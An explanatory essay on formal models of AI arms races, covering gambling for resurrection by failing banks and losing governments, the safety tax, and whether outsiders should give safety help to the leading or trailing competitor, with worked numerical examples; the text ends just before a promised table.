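# Does Helping the Trailing Side in an AI Race Make It Safer? Gambling by Laggards and the Choice of Who Gets Safety Help

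## Why a losing competitor may gamble, and what a cost of safety is

Someone gambles for resurrection when they are losing, see little chance of recovering by being cautious, and so take a riskier course. Economists use the term for insolvent banks that make speculative investments, and political scientists use it for heads of government who prolong a war that is going badly. Some formal models of technology races predict that a state or company trailing its rival in a dangerous technology, such as military AI, will gamble in the same way, deploying a system it does not yet understand because waiting would probably mean defeat.

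These models matter to researchers and governments who know how to make AI systems safer and have to decide whom to share that knowledge with. If the trailing competitor takes the largest risks, making safety easier for it may reduce the danger, but may also make a reckless option look acceptable or bring it closer to the leader, who may then become less careful. Work on the question therefore supports three different policies: help the side that is behind, help the side that is ahead, or hold back small safety improvements. The case for each depends on why a losing competitor gambles.

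### Failing banks

This reasoning predates its name. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why large firms are not owned by one person who puts up a small share of the capital and borrows the rest. They argued that no one would lend $100 million to a firm in which the owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to pick ventures with a very high payoff and a very low chance of success. The owner would get most of the gain from a success, while the lenders would bear most of the loss from a failure. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with liability limited to a small stake.

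The formal version of the argument compares two projects with the same expected payoff but different spreads of results. Lenders receive the face value of the debt if the firm turns out to be worth at least that much, and whatever the firm is worth if it does not. The owner gets everything above the face value. A wider spread therefore raises the value of the owner's share and lowers the value of the debt, even though the firm is worth the same. The owner may even prefer a project with a lower expected payoff if the debt loses more value than the firm does.

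Ordinary lenders can anticipate such gambling, and they pay less for the debt or write restrictions into the contract. Depositors with a government guarantee have much less reason to protect themselves. Depositors at American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which lent mainly for house purchases, had such a guarantee. In 1981, 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money, and a surge in interest rates had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. Regulators merged or liquidated only some of the worst cases and let many other insolvent thrifts stay open. *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987) called these thrifts "zombies".

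Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, explain what an insolvent thrift that was still open could gain from a high-risk investment. If the investment failed, the owners lost little or nothing, because the thrift was already insolvent and the federal insurer would have to cover the additional losses. If it paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the profit. Romer and Weingast thought that this behavior, known as gambling for resurrection, might well account for most of the growth in the cost of the crisis. In late 1985 the head of the regulator told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14–15 billion. Nearly two years later the estimated shortfall was $50 billion, and by 1989 it was $200 billion. A property slump in the oil states and some fraud also contributed.

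The incentive to gamble depends on the limit on the owner's losses, and one proposed remedy was to raise that limit. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, observed that once shareholders' capital falls below zero, they lose interest in paying to keep control of the institution. He suggested making them personally liable for a multiple of the par value of their shares, so that they would still have something to lose after the capital was gone.

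Owners of a troubled bank often still have something to lose. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 mostly acted cautiously, slowing their lending, issuing shares and cutting dividends. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), by the same economists, lists forces that weaken the temptation to gamble, including regulation, the managers' own interests and charter value, which is the value of the licence to keep operating as a bank. Distress is broader than insolvency, so the 2019 finding is compatible with gambling by zombie thrifts, but it counts against the idea that anyone who falls behind will gamble.

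### Losing wars

Political scientists found a similar problem between leaders and the public. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), Downs and Rocke modelled citizens who know less about a foreign conflict than their leader does. The citizens cannot tell whether the decision to fight was sensible, so they have to judge the leader by the war's outcome. The threat of dismissal after a defeat deters reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue it even when a fully informed public would end it, because stopping means removal from office.

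Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that the gamble does not require any hidden information. In their model a leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of n people. A war outcome x gives each of them a probability s(x) of supporting the leader, and the leader's chance of survival is then approximately

Φ[√n × (s(x) − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve shaped like a stretched S. On the lower part of the S the curve gets steeper as the outcome improves. A leader who expects to end up there gains more from a good surprise than he loses from an equally large bad one, and so prefers a gamble to its average result. On the upper part the curve flattens and the same leader avoids risk. The taste for risk comes from the leader's position, and the model needs no assumption about a bold temperament.

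Their case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders believed that a long war meant defeat. They also feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, since they had refused the political reforms that might have satisfied the working class. They chose submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders knew about the submarine threat but were confident of eventual victory. They offered terms that they expected Germany to reject, preferring to face the gamble rather than make the concessions needed to prevent it.

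### Leader, laggard and shared disaster

Both sides in a race choose how much risk to take and keep adjusting it as their positions change. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson studied a contest in which two players can change how widely the gap between them fluctuates, but not its average drift. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the risky move can also change a player's average progress, and players may drop out. A follower who is not far behind stays in, hoping that the risky move will close the gap. If the variance of that move shrinks to zero, even a very small lead is enough to make the follower quit.

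In these games, a failed gamble only worsens the gambler's position in the contest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a technology that can harm both sides when it fails. Two states compete to be the first to deploy it successfully, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. The leader is the state that is ahead, the laggard is the one behind, and the gap is the difference between them in capability or knowledge. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

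A disaster here is a failure of the technology that harms every competitor. Stafford and colleagues mention an AI system for intelligence analysis that wrongly concludes an attack is imminent and recommends striking first, and a weapon of mass destruction that ends up with terrorists. The winner of the race receives a payoff of 0 and the loser receives −e, but if a disaster happens, both receive −1. The number e is the enmity between the competitors, meaning how bad a rival's victory is for them, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Britain would hardly give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, so e is low for that pair, but it is much higher for Russia and the United States. In the model e is always below 1, so even a bitter enemy would rather lose than cause a disaster.

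Each competitor's best choice depends on what the other does, so researchers use models of this kind to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Many such models now exist, but Fernández Domingos and Han pointed out in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) that direct evidence on how people behave in these races is still limited.

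The owner of an insolvent thrift could leave the losses from a failed investment to the insurer and the taxpayer, which economists call moral hazard. A laggard in the AI race who causes a disaster suffers it too. Gambling makes sense for the laggard only if it is already likely to lose, losing is nearly as bad as disaster, and taking the risk gives it some real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner near the end of a race who can still win, but only by cutting corners. A runner a little further behind has no hope of winning and gives up.

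### The cost of safety

Caution is a disadvantage in a race because the safer version of a technology usually arrives later or is less powerful. The cost of safety is the speed or performance that a competitor gives up to reach a given level of safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this the safety tax, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He used it for the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

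Jensen and colleagues put the idea into two equations. A developer divides its computing power between performance (the amount X_p) and safety (the amount X_s), and gets

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of no disaster. B and A measure how productive computing power is in each use, and β and α measure how quickly the results grow as the developer adds more. θ is the main measure of the safety tax. When θ is large, every improvement in performance makes the system harder to keep safe. When θ is zero or negative, performance and safety no longer conflict. Self-driving cars may come close to that, since few customers would buy one that did not drive both well and safely.

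### A laggard with two options

A small example with made-up numbers shows when the laggard benefits from gambling. The laggard has a cautious option and a fast one, and the leader behaves the same way whichever one the laggard picks. The cautious option gives the laggard a 10% chance of winning, with a 2% chance of disaster. The fast option raises these chances to 30% and 22%. In all remaining cases the laggard loses.

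Write w for the laggard's chance of winning and d for the chance of disaster. It loses with probability 1 − w − d, so its expected payoff is

−e × (1 − w − d) − d = −e + e × w − (1 − e) × d.

The first term on the right, −e, is the payoff from certain defeat. The chance of winning recovers part of that loss, in proportion to e. The chance of disaster makes things worse than defeat, in proportion to 1 − e. The laggard therefore prefers the fast option when

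e × (gain in chance of winning) > (1 − e) × (added chance of disaster).

The quantity 1 − e is what the laggard can lose beyond the race itself, and it corresponds to the capital that a bank's owners still have at stake. As enmity (e) approaches 1, this quantity shrinks towards zero, so the laggard, like the zombie thrift, has almost nothing more to lose.

In the example, the fast option adds 20 percentage points to both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster, so the laggard gambles whenever e is above 0.5. At e = 0.6, the fast option is worth −0.508 and the cautious one −0.548. The laggard therefore raises everyone's risk of disaster from 2% to 22% for a gain of only 0.04. At e = 0.4, the cautious option is worth more, so the laggard chooses it.

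### Two kinds of help

An outsider who wants to lower that risk can improve either option. Speeding up the cautious option lets the laggard stay equally safe while losing less speed. Making the fast option safer lowers the chance of disaster when the laggard uses its most powerful and least understood system. "Lowering the cost of safety" can mean either kind of help, but the two have different effects. The last two rows of the table show an example of each.

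| Laggard's option | Wins | Loses | Disaster | Payoff at e = 0.6 | Payoff at e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 88% | 2% | −0.548 | −0.372 |
| Fast | 30% | 48% | 22% | −0.508 | −0.412 |
| Cautious, made faster | 20% | 78% | 2% | −0.488 | −0.332 |
| Fast, made safer | 30% | 58% | 12% | −0.468 | −0.352 |

Raising the cautious option's chance of winning to 20% stops a laggard with e = 0.6 from gambling. Caution is then worth −0.488 to the laggard, compared with −0.508 for the fast option, and the disaster risk falls from 22% to 2%. This laggard switches only when caution wins more than about 16.7% of the time, so help that left the chance below that level would have had no effect. A more hostile laggard needs more help: at e = 0.9, the cautious option would have to win almost 28% of the time, nearly as often as the fast one.

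Cutting the fast option's disaster risk from 22% to 12% can lower or raise the overall risk, depending on the laggard. The laggard with e = 0.6 still gambles, so the risk falls from 22% to 12%. The laggard with e = 0.4 was cautious before the help, but the fast option is now worth −0.352 to it, against −0.372 for caution. It therefore starts to gamble, and the risk rises from 2% to 12%. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. This laggard switches when the fast option's disaster risk drops below about 15.3%. From there, the overall risk stays above its original 2% until the fast option is as safe as the cautious one was.

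Both kinds of help together can do less good than the first kind alone. If the cautious option wins 20% of the time and the fast option causes disaster only 12% of the time, choosing the fast option raises the chances of winning and of disaster by ten percentage points each, so the tipping point returns to e = 0.5. The laggard with e = 0.6 would not have gambled if the help had only sped up the cautious option, but now gambles again, with a 12% risk of disaster.

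Safety work does not always help only the cautious option or only the fast one. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, a higher A improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by the same proportion at every level of performance. A lower θ improves them most where performance is high, which makes it closer to help for the fast option. Assurance methods, which are ways to show that a system behaves as intended, such as testing, verification and run-time monitoring, can also help either option. A quicker way to test a drone that engineers already understand well lets a military field the cautious system sooner, while a monitor that shuts down a new autonomous swarm when it behaves strangely makes the fast system less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on the safety of a less potent version of a technology, so that states choose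 it over a riskier one.

Helping the laggard also affects the leader. When faster caution stops the laggard with e = 0.6 from gambling, the leader's chance of winning rises from 48% to 78%, and it faces a much smaller risk of disaster. If the same help goes to the laggard with e = 0.4, which would not have gambled anyway, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 78% and the risk of disaster stays at 2%. The example holds the leader's behaviour fixed, but a real leader that saw its margin shrink might cut its own safety to regain it.

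## The case for helping the laggard: a capable competitor that is behind cuts corners

A laggard can become less dangerous by catching up. In the race that Stafford and colleagues model, a bitter rival that is behind but has a weapon with some chance of working deploys it before understanding it properly. Once that rival knows as much as the leader, it can get the same performance from a weapon it understands better, so it takes less risk. This is the main theoretical argument for helping the side that is behind. But the model also implies that closing the gap raises the risk if the rivals are less hostile or the laggard's weapon hardly works.

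### How the race works

Each competitor has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both competitors can see both levels. They then decide, at the same time, whether to deploy the technology and how capable a version to use, up to their own level. A competitor at level 2, for example, can deploy a version of capability 1 or 2, or wait. If the race is still open at the end of the period, each competitor below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. The laggard can therefore catch up with the leader, or overtake it, by luck.

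An attempt to deploy can end in victory, disaster or no result. The chance of no result is σ1 for a version of capability 1 and σ2 for a version of capability 2. Since σ2 is smaller than σ1, the more capable version is more likely to settle the race. If a competitor deploys the most capable version its knowledge allows, the chance of disaster is δ0, which Stafford and colleagues call the full implementation risk. If it stops one level short, the chance falls to δ1, the partial implementation risk. The chance of victory is 1 − σ − δ.

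When both competitors deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt has no result. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. A competitor that reaches level 3, which represents complete mastery, can no longer fail or cause a disaster. It wins in the next period unless its rival has also reached level 3, in which case each has an even chance of winning.

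Governments have faced this trade-off between performance and safety before. Stafford and colleagues cite President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. This improved their chances of stopping an invasion quickly, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk that someone further down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

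With the payoffs given earlier (0 for winning, −e for losing, −1 for a disaster), Stafford and colleagues look for Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each competitor's choice depends only on the current knowledge levels and is the best one in every position the race could reach. This excludes pacts in which each side threatens to punish the other for past behaviour. The equilibria are also symmetric, so both competitors would act the same way in the same position, and neither chooses at random. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the lowest risk of disaster over the whole race. Their results therefore describe rivals who settle on the safest stable behaviour. Real rivals may do worse, since in some cases each side would hold back only if it expected the other to do so.

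They illustrate their main result with δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01. The value of σ1 can then lie anywhere between 0.85 and 0.89, because the model requires that even the laggard has some chance of winning and that a more capable version always wins more often. With σ1 = 0.86, a single attempt has these odds:

| Who deploys | Capability of the version | Victory | No result | Disaster |
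|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, at level 1 | 1 | 3% | 86% | 11% |
| Leader, at level 2 | 1 | 13% | 86% | 1% |
| Leader, at level 2 | 2 | 14% | 75% | 11% |

The leader has little reason to use the best version of its weapon, which wins only slightly more often than the simpler one but is eleven times as likely to cause a disaster. The laggard has no safer version, so it can either wait or deploy a weapon that is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

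### When the gap is more dangerous than a tie

Proposition 2 in the working paper compares the risk of disaster in a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with the risk in a tie, with both at level 2. The answer depends on enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. This is 1 − σ1, the chance that an attempt with a version of capability 1 settles the race, whether by victory or by disaster. The proposition applies when δ1 is low enough, δ0 is in a middle range and α is either low enough or high enough. There is then a threshold τ such that:

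- if e × (1 − σ1) is above τ, the gap is more dangerous than the tie;
- if e × (1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie is more dangerous than the gap;
- if e × (1 − σ1) is at or below 2δ1, there is no risk in either position.

By the proposition, τ lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, or between 0.02 and 0.15 for these values. Calculating when the laggard starts to deploy gives a τ of about 0.11. The table gives the risk of disaster over the whole race for several combinations of enmity and σ1.

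| Enmity (e) | σ1 | e × (1 − σ1) | Risk in the gap | Risk in the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.133 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.0195 | 0% | 0% |

At e = 0.95, the laggard gambles. Progress is so slow, at 1% per period, that the race nearly always ends with a deployment rather than with somebody reaching level 3. The laggard is therefore choosing between its own deployment ending the race and the leader's doing so. If its own deployment ends the race, the laggard has a 3 in 14 chance of victory and an 11 in 14 chance of disaster, for an average payoff of −0.79. If the leader's deployment ends the race, the laggard almost certainly loses, and its average payoff is −0.95.

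Over the whole race, deploying raises the laggard's chance of winning from about 3% to 11%, and the risk of disaster from about 7% to 41%. With enmity at 0.95, the laggard still prefers to deploy, because it considers a disaster only 0.05 worse than defeat. The leader keeps using its simpler version, so the laggard's attempts cause about eleven in twelve disasters. If the laggard catches up before it deploys anything, the risk of disaster drops to 7%.

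A laggard with e = 0.5 and σ1 = 0.87 makes the same comparison and waits. If its own attempt ended the race, the outcome would be worth −0.85 to it on average, compared with −0.54 if the leader's attempt did, because defeat is now only half as bad as disaster. While the laggard is behind, only the leader deploys, using the simpler version with its 1% risk. If the laggard catches up, both sides deploy versions with that same risk. The race then tends to end sooner, leaving less time for either side to reach the safe third level, so the tie is a few hundredths of a percentage point more dangerous.

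Closing the gap can do more harm than that in the middle range. At e = 0.16, the leader also prefers to wait while it is ahead. It will probably win or draw level without losing much, so even a 1% risk is not worth taking. The danger begins only if the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3, which happens about half the time. Bringing the laggard level at the start would double the risk, from 3.6% to 7.2%.

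At e = 0.15, both competitors wait for level 3 even when they are tied. A tied competitor that waits has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is −e/2, or −0.075. Deploying the simpler version once would settle the race 13% of the time, which would reduce that expected loss by 13%, or 0.00975. But it would also carry a 1% risk of disaster, which would lower the expected payoff by 0.01. Waiting is slightly better, so neither competitor takes any risk. The boundary at 2δ1 comes from this comparison, because a single attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − σ1) × e/2 is greater than δ1.

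### Why a laggard that has caught up is more careful

The laggard has the same goals after it catches up. At e = 0.95 it would still accept a large risk to avoid defeat, but it no longer needs to. A version of capability 1 settles the race as often as before, and the laggard now understands it well enough to cut the risk of disaster from 11% to 1%. Most of the attempts that would have ended in disaster now end in victory, so its chance of winning with each attempt rises from 3% to 13%. In terms of the made-up two-option example, knowledge has given the laggard a cautious option that also offers a good chance of winning.

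Catching up also gives the laggard a more powerful version, and the argument works only if the laggard chooses not to deploy it. With these numbers, it holds back for the same reason as the leader, because deploying that version would raise the risk of disaster by ten percentage points and the chance of victory by only one. If the most powerful version were safer, or the simpler one much weaker, tied rivals might both deploy the most powerful version they know how to build. This is why Proposition 2 requires the full implementation risk to be low enough for a desperate laggard to accept but high enough for a competitor with a better alternative to refuse.

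An outsider who wants the benefits of a tie would also have to help the laggard catch up very quickly, before it deploys. At e = 0.95 and σ1 = 0.86, a race that starts with a gap lasts fewer than four periods on average, while the laggard needs about a hundred periods to learn what the leader already knows. Without help, the laggard catches up in under 3% of races.

### Three kinds of laggard

Stafford and colleagues find that the shared risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it has little chance of deploying the technology successfully, even by cutting corners. The risk rises as the laggard gains the ability to act while still behind, and can fall again when it is close enough to the leader to compete without recklessness. Because the basic model has only a few knowledge levels, it compares a clear gap with an exact tie. They do not think an exact tie is necessary for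 the risk to fall, and suggest that rivals may grow more cautious as the gap shrinks.

Help can move a rival from the harmless first group into the dangerous second one. Suppose that enmity is 0.95 and σ1 is 0.888, so that the laggard wins with only 0.2% of its attempts and causes a disaster with 11%. Even a bitter enemy will not deploy at those odds, so it waits, and the risk over the whole race is about 8%, nearly all of it from the leader. If help with the simpler version of the weapon then lowers σ1 to 0.86, the laggard's chance of winning with each attempt is still only 3%, but that is enough to make it deploy, and the overall risk rises to 41%. To bring the risk back down, the helper would also have to supply the knowledge that separates level 1 from level 2.

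The model applies the same σ1 to both competitors, so in this example the leader's simple version also improves, from a 10% to a 13% chance of victory. But the laggard causes most of the extra disasters by deploying at all.

A helper therefore needs to know where the laggard stands, and a government is unlikely to know this precisely about a rival's weapons programme. The same difficulty affects leaks and espionage. Stafford and colleagues consider a world in which cyber-espionage makes secrets hard to keep. Two hostile rivals who end up with the same knowledge should then take less risk than if one were behind. But stolen knowledge could also make incapable laggards capable, and a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to exploit it before it disappeared.

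### How widely the result applies

In one extension of their basic model, Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster mainly harms the competitor that causes it. Their example of this private risk is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. When risks are private, no competitor needs to deploy early to stop a reckless rival from harming everyone. But the winner still imposes a loss on the loser, and Proposition 2 still holds.

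In the basic model, the third level is perfectly safe, which gives competitors a strong reason to wait. Another extension gives level 3 the same kind of risk as the lower levels, and the race can have a large gap or a small one. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when one or both are low.

With three competitors, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when either enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. In that case, an outsider might do best by helping only one of two laggards.

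The result can also hold outside the conditions of Proposition 2. If even the simpler version is risky enough, tied competitors do not deploy at all before level 3, so the tie carries no risk and is at least as safe as the gap. If both versions are fairly safe, competitors use their most powerful one throughout, but a tie can still be safer when enmity and low-tech performance are high. The laggard's progress then helps by making it more likely that someone wins, or reaches the risk-free level, before a disaster happens.

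In other models too, a laggard may press on while the leader holds back, but not all of them support closing the gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every economically relevant field) or pause. Racing increases a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In one situation, called Subversion, the leader is in a strong enough position to pause, and the laggard races to overtake it.

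Their formulas can be used to compare an uneven contest between two states with an even one. In both, the winner gets everything, the outcome depends closely on capability (σ = 0.1 in their notation, unrelated to the σ of Stafford and colleagues), and a safe defeat is valued halfway between victory and catastrophe. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both pause, the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. The leader still pauses, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 2.9%. If the two states are equally capable, both race and the risk is 15%.

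In this second model, catching up does not give the laggard a safer way to win. States can only race or pause, and racing is just as dangerous for a state that has caught up as for one that is behind. Equality helps only if catastrophe is bad enough. Once the drop from a safe defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times the drop from victory to a safe defeat, equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause, provided that they trust each other. A laggard with only a 5% chance of winning would refuse to join that pause until the ratio reached about 3.9. The benefit of closing the gap therefore depends on whether the laggard has a safer option once it has caught up, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues the only such option is a joint pause.

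A laggard's haste is not always dangerous in itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies whose shared risk depends on how far the more advanced one has moved beyond a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops at its preferred distance from the threshold and waits for safety research to advance or its rival to draw level. If they are tied and not too far beyond the threshold, both hold back. The laggard's speed adds no immediate risk, because its systems are less capable than ones that already exist. Stafford and colleagues instead assume that a less knowledgeable competitor is more dangerous with the same technology. That seems more plausible for a military fielding a weapon it has barely tested than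 for a company training a model that its rival surpassed a year earlier.

### Who should help, and with what

Stafford and colleagues ask whether middle powers should try to change the gap between great powers. In their example, hostility is growing between the United States and China, and one of them leads in some autonomous weapon, so the other is willing to gamble on its most advanced design. Their model suggests that other countries might make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. In the basic model, a leader that reaches level 3 (complete mastery) wins at once and without risk, so helping it get there would be even better than creating a tie. But this assumes that complete mastery is possible.

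Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from their results. They describe the work as preliminary and doubt that changing the gap between competitors is the best thing an outsider can do. They would rather outsiders try to reduce enmity by building institutions that create trust, or use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially dangerous technology. They see the model as a way to identify the dangerous moments in a race.

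The model's results support this preference. At σ1 = 0.86, lowering enmity from 0.95 to 0.75 stops the laggard from deploying while it is behind and cuts the risk from 41% to 7%. This reduction is as large as the laggard could achieve by catching up. In the model, lowering enmity never raises the risk, but narrowing the gap sometimes does. However, persuading the United States and China to trust each other may be much harder than sharing a technical discovery.

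The leader could also provide the help itself in exchange for a concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines pacts in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances and other factors also contributed to this restraint, and critics of the treaty argue that civilian help has itself spread weapons technology.

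Money would not work as well as knowledge in such a pact. A leader that pays its rival every year will stop once it is too far ahead for the rival to threaten it, and a rival that receives a single large payment can take the money and go on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, so the leader continues to have a reason to honor the pact. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, a pact of this kind can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A pact can also guard against help merely turning a harmless laggard into a capable one, because the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in exchange.

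None of these results is directly about sharing safety methods, so the conclusion that outsiders should give assurance methods to a laggard is an inference from the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In that model, a laggard that catches up gains knowledge of the technology as a whole, which makes its existing version safer but also lets it build a more powerful one. An assurance method, such as a better way to test a targeting system, might make the existing version safer without helping the laggard build a more powerful one.

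For a very hostile and capable laggard, the inference looks sound. In the earlier case with e = 0.95 and σ1 = 0.86, the laggard was going to deploy anyway. A new method that lowered its risk of disaster from 11% to 5% per attempt, with everything else unchanged, would therefore cut the risk over the whole race from 41% to about 20%. A method that lowered the risk per attempt to 1% would cut the overall risk to 7%, the same as in a tie, without giving the laggard a more powerful weapon.

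The leader's chance of winning would stay at about 48%, because the avoided disasters would become victories for the laggard. The leader would gain only slightly, since at this level of enmity it regards defeat as almost as bad as disaster. It therefore has little reason to help make its rival safer, and help is more likely to come from a third party that wants to avoid disaster but doesn't care who wins.

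The inference is weaker for a less hostile laggard that has so far chosen to wait. In this model, a competitor at level 1 has no cautious version, so an assurance method can only make its one risky version safer, which may persuade it to deploy.

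## The case for helping the leader: a narrower gap can make the leader less careful

A leader that is well ahead can spend time on safety without losing its lead. Help for the laggard shrinks that lead, and the leader may respond by becoming less careful. The shared risk can then rise even if the laggard becomes more careful. The laggard does gamble in the model of Stafford and colleagues, but this argument doesn't depend on that. In one of the first formal models of an AI race, the leader cuts corners only because the laggard could do so.

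### A threat that the laggard never carries out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models build on it. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, always wins.

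The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner can cause a disaster, because the race ends as soon as one team has built its AI. A team receives 1 if its own AI works as intended, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. These are the payoffs of Stafford and colleagues with 1 added to each, so e has the same meaning in both models.

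Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. Its safety must therefore be just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

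s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is the enmity, because the laggard would gain by overtaking a safer leader. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader chooses complete safety. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the gap to 0.1 raises the risk to 80%, while widening it to 0.5 removes the risk.

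The laggard plans to be even less careful than the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's planned safety as 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.2 in this example. At that level the laggard just matches the leader's score, so the leader would lose if it became any more careful. But the laggard never wins, so its plan never harms anyone and all of the risk comes from the leader.

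Adding competitors also raises the risk, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. When Armstrong and colleagues draw capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and set enmity to 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Help that turns a bystander into a serious competitor can therefore be as harmful as help that narrows an existing gap.

### When the leader cannot see the gap

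Military programmes are often secret, and a leader cannot respond to a gap it does not know about. Armstrong and colleagues also solved a version in which each team knows only its own capability, and that both capabilities were drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. A team with capability x then has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. With two teams, the balance gives

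s = x/(1 + e).

Less capable teams choose less safety here, which broadly fits the idea of gambling for resurrection. At e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6. But the more capable team always wins, so a weak team's low safety matters only when its rival is even weaker.

In this version, secret help that leaves the laggard behind has no effect on the risk, because the leader's safety depends only on its own capability and its beliefs about rivals in general, and the help changes neither. If the leader learns of the help or comes to expect it, the reasoning about a visible gap applies again.

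Keeping capabilities secret can be safer or more dangerous than revealing them, depending on μ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. With μ = 2, the figures are 19% and 23%. Risk is high under private information only if both teams are weak, but under public information it is high whenever the two are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

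### Cheaper safety for one side

So far the gap has been a difference in capability, but a helper who shares assurance methods changes how much a team must give up to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team gives up the same amount for the same level of safety, so their report does not cover this case. The calculation below extends their model to it.

Suppose a new method reduces the speed a competitor loses for any level of safety to a fraction k of what it was, so the competitor's score becomes c − k × s. With k = 0.8, for example, the competitor loses 20% less speed for the same level of safety. The method saves the most speed when its user is careful, like the help that sped up the cautious option in the earlier two-option example, except that here the leader can respond.

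The leader again chooses the highest safety at which the laggard does not gain by overtaking. The laggard's payoff from letting the leader win is still (1 − e) × s, but the safety at which it can overtake depends on who has the method:

- If only the laggard has it, the laggard can overtake with a safety just below (s − Δ)/k. Setting this equal to (1 − e) × s gives s = Δ/(1 − k(1 − e)).
- If both have it, the leader's score falls by only k × s, so the laggard can overtake with a safety just below (k × s − Δ)/k. The result is s = Δ/(k × e).
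- If only the leader has it, the laggard must drop just below k × s − Δ, which gives s = Δ/(k − 1 + e).

The leader is completely safe if the formula gives a value above 1 or its denominator is zero or negative. The table shows the risk of disaster for a gap of 0.2 and k = 0.8.

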